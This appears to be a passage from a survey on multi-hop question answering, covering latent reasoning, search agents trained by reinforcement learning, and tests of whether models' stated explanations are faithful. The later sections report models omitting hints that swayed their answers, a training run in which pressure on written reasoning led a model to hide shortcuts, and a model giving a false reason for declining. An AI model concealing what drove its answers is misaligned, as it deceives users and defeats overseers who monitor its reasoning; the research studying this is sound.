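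In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) first removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they shortened "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to either. They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

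To find where the bridge entity appears, researchers copied the model's activations at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to describe something. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the activations encoded him. This method detected the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the question correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity in correctly answered questions first appeared around layer 9 on average, and the final answer around layer 14.

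When the same model failed, the bridge entity appeared around layer 12. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second hop can start too late, in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs. The delay occurred in four of their six models. Their better evidence comes from back-patching, in which they copied the numbers from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. Depending on the model and the position in the prompt, the model then answered 32% to 66% of the failed questions correctly with at least one pair of layers. A model with 40 layers has 780 such pairs, so some of these successes may be luck, and nobody could choose the right pair without knowing the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether hops follow the order of the layers.

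When a model answers a two-hop question about real facts, it may have learned the combination directly in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Latent reasoning is therefore possible, but knowing both facts is not enough for it.

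In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found a similar limit in small models trained on an artificial corpus. A standard model answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Running the layers twice gives the second hop access to the early layers, but this did not help by itself. It worked when the model passed the bridge entity to the second run as an ordinary input word and training rewarded only the answer. When the model was instead trained on every word, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then declined.

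### Silent and written-out reasoning

Writing the steps out works much like Zhang and Chen's modification, because the bridge entity's name becomes part of the text that the model processes next. When Jin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason in writing before answering, exact match rose from 12.0% to 23.2% on Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions, but fell from 18.3% to 9.2% on HotpotQA. Long-winded final answers may partly explain the fall. After training with rewards for correct answers, a version that reasoned in writing reached 24.2% on HotpotQA.

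Newer models can do considerably more multi-hop reasoning without writing out the intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The question templates combine facts that rarely occur together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

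| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers add no information but give the model more positions at which to compute, and they raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

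Language models find it easier to retrieve several facts than to use one fact to find the next. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time when it had to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equaled such a sum, it was right 36.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the scores were 85.7% and 7.3%.

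Language models can fail to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, even when the prompt supplies those facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to eight billion parameters and gave them three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Most models did no better than guessing among the three years when asked for the birth year of a person in the second group. The largest standard models reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Opus 4.5 did far better in a related test by Greenblatt, making no mistakes on two or three hops when it was given a lookup table for each hop and the problem and tables were repeated.

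### Training agents to search

In HotpotQA's full-wiki setting, a system had to give one answer to each question from one collection of text. Researchers now use the questions to train agents, which are language models that can call a search program several times before answering. In Jin and colleagues' Search-R1, the model writes its reasoning and a query, a program adds three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model continues until it answers or runs out of turns.

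They trained it by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop questions. The model tries each question, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The reward $r$ depends only on whether the answer matches the gold answer exactly:

$$r = \text{EM}(a_{\text{predicted}},\ a_{\text{gold}})$$

The table shows exact match on HotpotQA. Where Jin and colleagues trained two versions of a model, it gives the better score.

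| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly from memory | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Trained to reason in writing, no search | 20.8% | 24.2% |
| One search, then answer | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Search-R1 | 32.4% | 43.3% |

Search clearly adds something these models can't supply from memory. But a reward for a correct answer is the same whether the agent remembered the answer or found it by searching. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a correct answer as supported if it appeared in at least one passage the agent had retrieved. As Search-R1 training made a Qwen2.5-3B agent more accurate on Bamboogle, the supported share of its correct answers fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. On MuSiQue, the share fell from 88.3% to 71.8%. They report such a fall for only these two of their seven benchmarks, so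 it does not seem to have happened on HotpotQA.

Their explanation is in the arithmetic of the training method. For each question the agent makes $n$ attempts, and an attempt earns credit equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that retrieved the answer, and $\Delta$ the accuracy of those attempts minus the accuracy of the others. The attempts that retrieved the answer then receive a total credit of:

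$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

Suppose that three of five attempts retrieve the answer, but one of the three misreads it, while the other two attempts answer correctly from memory. The average reward is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, so each correct attempt gets a credit of 0.5 and the incorrect one gets −2. The credits of the three attempts that retrieved the answer add up to −1, so training makes that kind of search slightly less likely.

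Liu and colleagues changed the credit for each part of an attempt by up to 10%, depending on whether the search had found the answer and whether the agent had used it. Exact match on HotpotQA rose from 36.4% to 44.7% for the 3B model, and from 45.7% to 52.6% for a 30B model. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the supported share for the 3B model rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. This is a loose measure of support, because their program only looks for the answer's letters in the retrieved text, so a "no" counts as supported by any passage containing the word "north". It also doesn't check for the bridge paragraph.

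LiveBrowseComp found a heavier reliance on memory in much larger agents. On BrowseComp, one agent answered 44.5% of questions in at least one of four attempts without any tools. When six agents searched a collection stripped of every document that supported the answer, their average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any search. The paper concludes that agents mostly use search to confirm their guesses and abandon correct ones when they find no confirmation. An agent that drops an answer it can't support is arguably behaving well, but this scoring penalizes it. The way the agents searched is harder to defend. More than half of the queries came from their own guesses, and in the four agents with reported figures, fewer than a third of the useful documents influenced what the agent wrote in the next three rounds.

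### What happened to the supporting facts

HotpotQA's gold explanations could be used to check whether an agent found the right evidence, but many of these projects don't use them. Jin and colleagues report only how often the agent's answer exactly matches the gold one. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) give partial credit for answers that overlap with the gold one, but none for finding the right evidence.

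Other projects use part of the annotation in training. *SEEDS* (2026) describes an agent that earns a bonus for opening articles that contain supporting facts. The agent therefore gets credit for opening the bridge article even if that article doesn't mention the answer, a case that Liu and colleagues' measure would miss. The reward in *GRASP* (2026) also depends on the titles of these articles. Both reduce the gold explanation to a list of titles, so an agent earns the same credit whether or not it can tell which sentence matters.

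A reasonable argument for leaving the supporting sentences out of the score is that crowd workers marked them in two paragraphs, whereas an agent searches all of Wikipedia and may find the same fact in a different article. A strict comparison would count that as an error, as it did with relevant facts outside WorldTree's gold explanations. But if researchers score only the answer, they can't distinguish an agent that found both facts from one that found the second and guessed the first, or from one that searched but answered from memory without using the results.

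*Clearing the FoG* (2026) offers a compromise for agents that search a database of facts. The agent gets a separate reward for each gold fact it retrieves, and none for a fact it only remembers. A similar scheme for HotpotQA would need to accept any passage that states the required fact, and a person or a language model would have to judge which passages do.

### One answer under three conditions

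Suppose a model is asked for the former name of the animal that the Lomako Yokokala reserve protects, and it correctly answers "pygmy chimpanzee". If it had only the question, the answer came from its parameters or from a guess. It could have combined two facts, but it could also have learned this question, or guessed an African animal with a well-known former name. Asking it separately which animal the reserve protects would show whether it knows the first fact, but not whether it used that fact to answer. If it also answered correctly when asked only "What is the former name of the animal?", that would be a reason to doubt that it used the fact.

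If the model gives the same answer when supplied with the ten paragraphs, that is evidence that its memory and the text together were enough. If its answer changes when the text does, for example to match an invented former name in the bonobo paragraph, that is evidence that it read the text. Whether it also needed the paragraph on the reserve depends on the distractor paragraphs.

An agent that searches leaves a record of its queries and the passages they returned. If it looked up the reserve, received a passage that mentions bonobos, and only then searched for the bonobo's former name, the first hop probably guided the second. If its first query was already "bonobo former name", the first fact came from memory or a guess, but exact match gives both agents the same score.

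## Whether a stated explanation is the reason for the answer

A model that reads ten supplied paragraphs returns an answer and some sentences that are supposed to explain it, but no partial record of how it reached the answer, such as an agent's search log. The sentences may have played no part in producing the answer. Comparing them with a gold explanation can't show whether they did, so researchers change what the model reads or writes and check whether the answer changes.

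### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (faithfulness). In one of their examples, a judge sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would wrongly believe it shows how the program reached its prediction.

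Jacovi and Goldberg argue against any use of human judgement or gold annotations in measuring faithfulness. People can't tell from a model's explanation how it reached its answer, and a gold explanation records what the model should have relied on, which may not be what it did rely on.

They also rule out measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because its right answers come with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. The user study by Schuff and colleagues therefore shows that some explanations were more useful than others, but not whether they were faithful.

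An unfaithful explanation can still get a joint F1 of 1 on HotpotQA. For the question about the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company, one part of a model might find "head office in Delhi" by matching words. Another part, trained on the sentences crowd workers chose, might mark both that sentence and the one linking the family to the Oberoi Group, because both mention Oberoi. The model would not have used the sentence about the family to identify the company.

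### Explaining after, with or before the answer

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, study a system in which one model labels whether a sentence fits a picture and a second model then writes an explanation for that label. They warn that without a test of faithfulness, such an explanation at best approximates the first model's reasoning, and at worst only resembles the explanations that usually go with that label in the training data.

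Other systems produce the answer and the explanation together. Schuff and colleagues looked through the output of two such systems for HotpotQA and found that the systems repeatedly used facts they left out of the explanation and cited facts unrelated to the answer.

*Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (2022) has a model write the supporting facts and the answer as one sequence. It measures faithfulness by how often the answer appears in the facts the model wrote, and *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) uses the same measure for HotpotQA's bridge questions. This test is weak because the imaginary Oberoi model would pass it and, according to the 2022 paper, a system that extracts its answers could guarantee a perfect result by searching only the sentences it had already chosen.

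A third design lets the model answer only from the facts it has selected. In the "select and forget" system of Schuff and colleagues, only 1.5% of answers lay outside the selected sentences, compared with 11.6% for the existing system. However, unselected sentences could still affect its answers. When Schuff and colleagues deleted up to four of them, 13.9% of the answers changed, not much less than the existing system's 16.4%.

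The design allows this in at least two ways. Deleting text can change which sentences the system selects. The network also processes the whole text before it blanks out the unselected sentences, so its representation of the selected sentences can still contain information from the unselected ones. The system illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a claim to be interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other.

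### Removing the cited facts

Removal tests, such as the FARM score, check whether the answer changes when the cited facts are gone. Researchers may also run the model on the cited facts alone. Jacovi and Goldberg mention two measures based on this idea, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In one common form, with $p(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives its original answer $a$ to the text $x$, and $r$ for the cited facts:

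$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid r)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to 0. Suppose the Oberoi model gives "Delhi" a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.10 without the two cited sentences and 0.88 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 and sufficiency is 0.02. These scores would look excellent even if deleting only the sentence about the family lowered the probability to just 0.89. Researchers have to delete the cited facts one at a time to detect one that the model did not use.

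Schuff and colleagues deleted the cited sentences in order, starting with the one the system rated most relevant. After up to four deletions, 77.1% of the existing system's answers had changed, so nearly a quarter stayed the same without the sentences that supposedly explained them. For the "select and forget" system, 86.1% of answers changed.

Newer models depend even less on the evidence. Tao and colleagues repeated their deletion test on 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining information from several linked articles. The three 2026 models they tested answered about 98% correctly with the full text, and only 6.6% to 8.1% of deletions made a correct answer wrong.

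If one of these models cited the gold facts, its explanation would usually fail a removal test, but the explanation could still be faithful. The model may have taken the answer from the text when the text was there and relied on memory only when it wasn't. A removal test shows only which facts the model needed, and it may have used others as well.

One way to limit this problem is to tell the model not to answer from memory. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, took 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and replaced one key supporting fact in each text with an irrelevant one. They told 39 models to answer only from the supplied text, and to reply "I don't know" if the text lacked the necessary information. They use "faithful" to mean faithful to that text, so a model can fail without stating any explanation. The table shows some of the results.

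| Model | Answered without the key fact | Declined despite having it | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, written reasoning on | 32.2% | 5.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.8% | 5.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, written reasoning off | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, written reasoning on | 79.1% | 0.9% | 16.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 19.6% | 52.6% | 22.4% |

The last column is the share of questions that a model both answered correctly with the full text and declined to answer without the key fact. The best of the 39 models did both for only 55.3% of questions. Averaged over all question types in the study, 35 of the models were more likely to answer when they should have declined than to decline when they should have answered.

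These numbers probably overstate the fault on multi-hop questions. Many HotpotQA questions need only one of their gold paragraphs, so some of the altered texts may still have contained enough information to answer the question. Two postgraduate students checked the single-hop texts that Zhang and colleagues had altered and rejected almost a quarter of them, but all 1,000 multi-hop items were kept.

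Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that gave a false reason for declining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on single-hop questions with complete texts and multi-hop questions with incomplete ones. The model then declined 96.7% of the multi-hop questions when the text lacked the key fact, but also 95.6% when the text was complete. It had learned to decline multi-hop questions, although its reply implied that the text was insufficient. After training on complete and incomplete texts for the same questions, it wrongly declined 10.6% and wrongly answered 18.1%.

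### Corrupting the written steps

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can alter its steps instead of the text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this with multi-hop logic problems, arithmetic and sequences of brackets. It takes problems the model answered correctly, corrupts one step at a time in up to five places, and cuts everything after the corrupted step. The model must then answer from that point.

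For the invented question about the Larkmoor Bridge, the altered reasoning might read "Teresa Carvalho designed the bridge. Carvalho was born in Lyon." If the model now answers "France", the written birthplace determined its answer. If it still answers "Portugal", it may have ignored the altered step or corrected it from the article on Carvalho, so a model that checks its own work can look unfaithful.

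*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* compares the hops that models write with the gold hops. On MuSiQue, the larger models wrote a fully correct set of hops for about 45% to 65% of questions, although their answers were fairly accurate. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap, with very accurate answers and much less accurate hops. The comparison measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it relies on gold annotations. A model that took a shortcut and described it accurately would score badly.

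Contradictory questions can also expose an unfaithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where models give the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer, and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" to a HotpotQA comparison question asking whether Arthur Conan Doyle was born before Penelope Lively, and "yes" again when asked whether Lively was born first. The dates it cites then can't be the reason for both answers. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

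### Planting a hint

A hint test checks whether a model mentions something that is known to have influenced its answer. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its written reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

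Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) presents tests of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using six kinds of hint and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

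The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion, but only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. The final answers could also omit the hint because they are summaries. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

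Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is difficult. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is probably too wide to be explained by the choice of method.

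None of these hint experiments used HotpotQA or WorldTree, and the rates may not apply to them. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The shortcuts in multi-hop benchmarks, such as remembering the answer or finding only one actress who held a government position, are nearly all helpful. If the same pattern holds, models are least likely to mention this kind of shortcut.

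### Training on what a model writes

Training can make stated reasons less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also increased by 26%, the model left about 46 unmentioned at the end for every 11 at the start.

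The run was not part of any released model, but the evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change is fairly good. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Training on gold explanations carries a similar risk. It rewards a model for what its explanation contains, so the model can improve its score by imitating the annotators without changing how it answers. But Jiang and Bansal's model relied less on shortcuts when it learned to pick out the supporting facts.

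### What removal and hint tests can't show

A hint test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. A model's explanations could mention every hint and still omit that the model had remembered an answer, which the test doesn't check.

Removal tests have a different weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many assume each part of the input contributes independently to the answer. This assumption is least realistic for multi-hop questions, where one fact often matters only because of another. The sentence about Carvalho's birthplace doesn't help a reader who doesn't know that she designed the bridge. If deleting either sentence changes the answer, the model needed both, but it may not have used one to interpret the other.

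Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies what the model did. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular tasks or kinds of input instead. A model's explanations might be faithful enough to rely on for bridge questions but not for comparison questions.

### Scoring explanations by their virtues

An explanation can be faithful without being good. If a model wrote "I chose C because it was the longest option", that might be faithful, but a student would learn nothing about science from it. Explanatory competence, which is the ability to find and use the facts that show why something is so in new cases, needs measures separate from those for faithfulness.

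Philosophers use the term "inference to the best explanation" for choosing the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) turned this into a scoring method, IBE-Eval, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. A language model writes an explanation for each option as a series of if-then statements, and programs score both explanations on consistency, parsimony, coherence and uncertainty. A simple regression model combines the scores, and the option whose explanation scores higher becomes the answer.

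Parsimony has two measures. Depth is the number of rules that a proof of the conclusion needs, and drift is the number of new concepts that the explanation introduces. With $N_E$, $N_p$ and $N_c$ for the sets of nouns in the explanation, premise and conclusion:

$$\text{Drift} = |N_E \setminus (N_p \cup N_c)|$$

Suppose the premise is that a man rubbed two sticks together, and the options are that the sticks became warm or wet. An explanation for "warm" might be that if someone rubs sticks together, there is friction, and if there is friction, the sticks become warm. Its depth is 2 and its drift is 1, for "friction". For "wet", a model might write that if someone rubs sticks together, sap is squeezed from the wood, and if sap comes out, the sticks become wet. Its depth is also 2, but its drift is 2, for "sap" and "wood". Both explanations are consistent, so choosing between them depends on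 the other criteria.

The table shows how often each criterion picked the correct option on two question sets, COPA and E-CARE, when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Criterion | What a program measures | COPA | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether a logic program can prove the conclusion | 51% | 54% |
| Parsimony (depth) | Rules used in the proof | 67% | 66% |
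| Parsimony (drift) | New concepts introduced | 67% | 66% |
| Coherence | How strongly each "if" supports its "then" | 66% | 56% |
| Uncertainty | Hedging words such as "probably" | 70% | 59% |
| All combined | | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | | 59% | 43% |
| People | | 95% | 90% |

Consistency did little better than chance because the language models could write a consistent argument for the wrong answer too.

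The other results are weaker evidence about explanatory quality than they seem. On COPA, the best single criterion was uncertainty, but this may mainly be because the model could already identify the wrong option and hedged when prompted to defend it. Parsimony can also penalize a better explanation. Adding that friction makes the molecules in the sticks move faster would describe the mechanism but increase both depth and drift. Dalal and colleagues mention unification among the philosophical criteria, but they chose criteria that a program could compute from a single explanation, so IBE-Eval gives no credit for a principle that explains many other cases.

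IBE-Eval measures plausibility. Its scores correlate with people's judgements, and they don't show how the language model itself would have chosen.

### Changed facts and new cases

Someone who understands an explanation should be able to apply it to a case they haven't seen. Sia and colleagues test models in a similar way, by using the explanation to write a new case. In one example, a model labels the sentence "There are people playing the piano" as contradicting a picture. The explanation is that the people are playing woodwind instruments. A program then changes the sentence to "There are people playing woodwind instruments." If the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, the model should now accept the sentence, so the explanation was unfaithful if the model still labels it a contradiction.

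This test needs no gold explanation, but it depends on how well the sentences are rewritten. For example, given the sentence "The boy is outside" and the explanation that tire swings are usually outside, simple substitution produces "The boy is a tire swing". The expected label for a new sentence is also never "contradiction", so a model that tends to accept sentences will pass too easily.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) keeps each MuSiQue question but replaces every intermediate and final answer with a fictional one, and rewrites the paragraphs to match. For each hop, it also adds a false chain that branches off from the correct one and leads to a wrong answer of the same type. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact gold answer to 59.1% of the original MuSiQue questions and 44.3% of the changed versions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 54.9% and 40.3%.

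Without the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of the changed questions right, so it could not answer them from memory. Its memory could still lower its score, because Yun and colleagues kept the names in the question and the rewritten text could contradict what the model had learned about them. In a separate analysis, changing the facts lowered its score by 8.2 points, and adding the false chains lowered it by only 3.1 more. Tao and colleagues also replaced the names in the question, and their models' accuracy hardly changed until they added competing chains.

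Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave models the same questions with true texts and with texts that contradicted real facts. Qwen3.6-27B, with written reasoning on, answered 89.6% correctly from the true texts and 54.2% from the false ones, and none of the 39 models did better on the false ones. A model can therefore score low on changed facts because it tends to reject false statements, even when it is able to connect the facts.

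Using invented facts avoids that conflict and can also separate models that score similarly on ordinary questions. Tao and colleagues gave 16 models 216 questions about fictional facts spread through long documents. The best and worst models scored 59.2 percentage points apart, compared with 13.9 on the questions these were based on.

On both CRiT-QA and Tao and colleagues' questions, models are still scored only on their answers. A test of explanatory competence would also have to score the explanation in each new case. For the WorldTree question about two sticks, the new cases could be a drill turning against a plank and a drill resting on it. The model should predict that only the turning drill gets hot, and cite friction only in that case. To reduce how much the model can rely on memory, researchers could replace friction with an invented principle about fictional materials and check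 whether the model applies it to the right cases.
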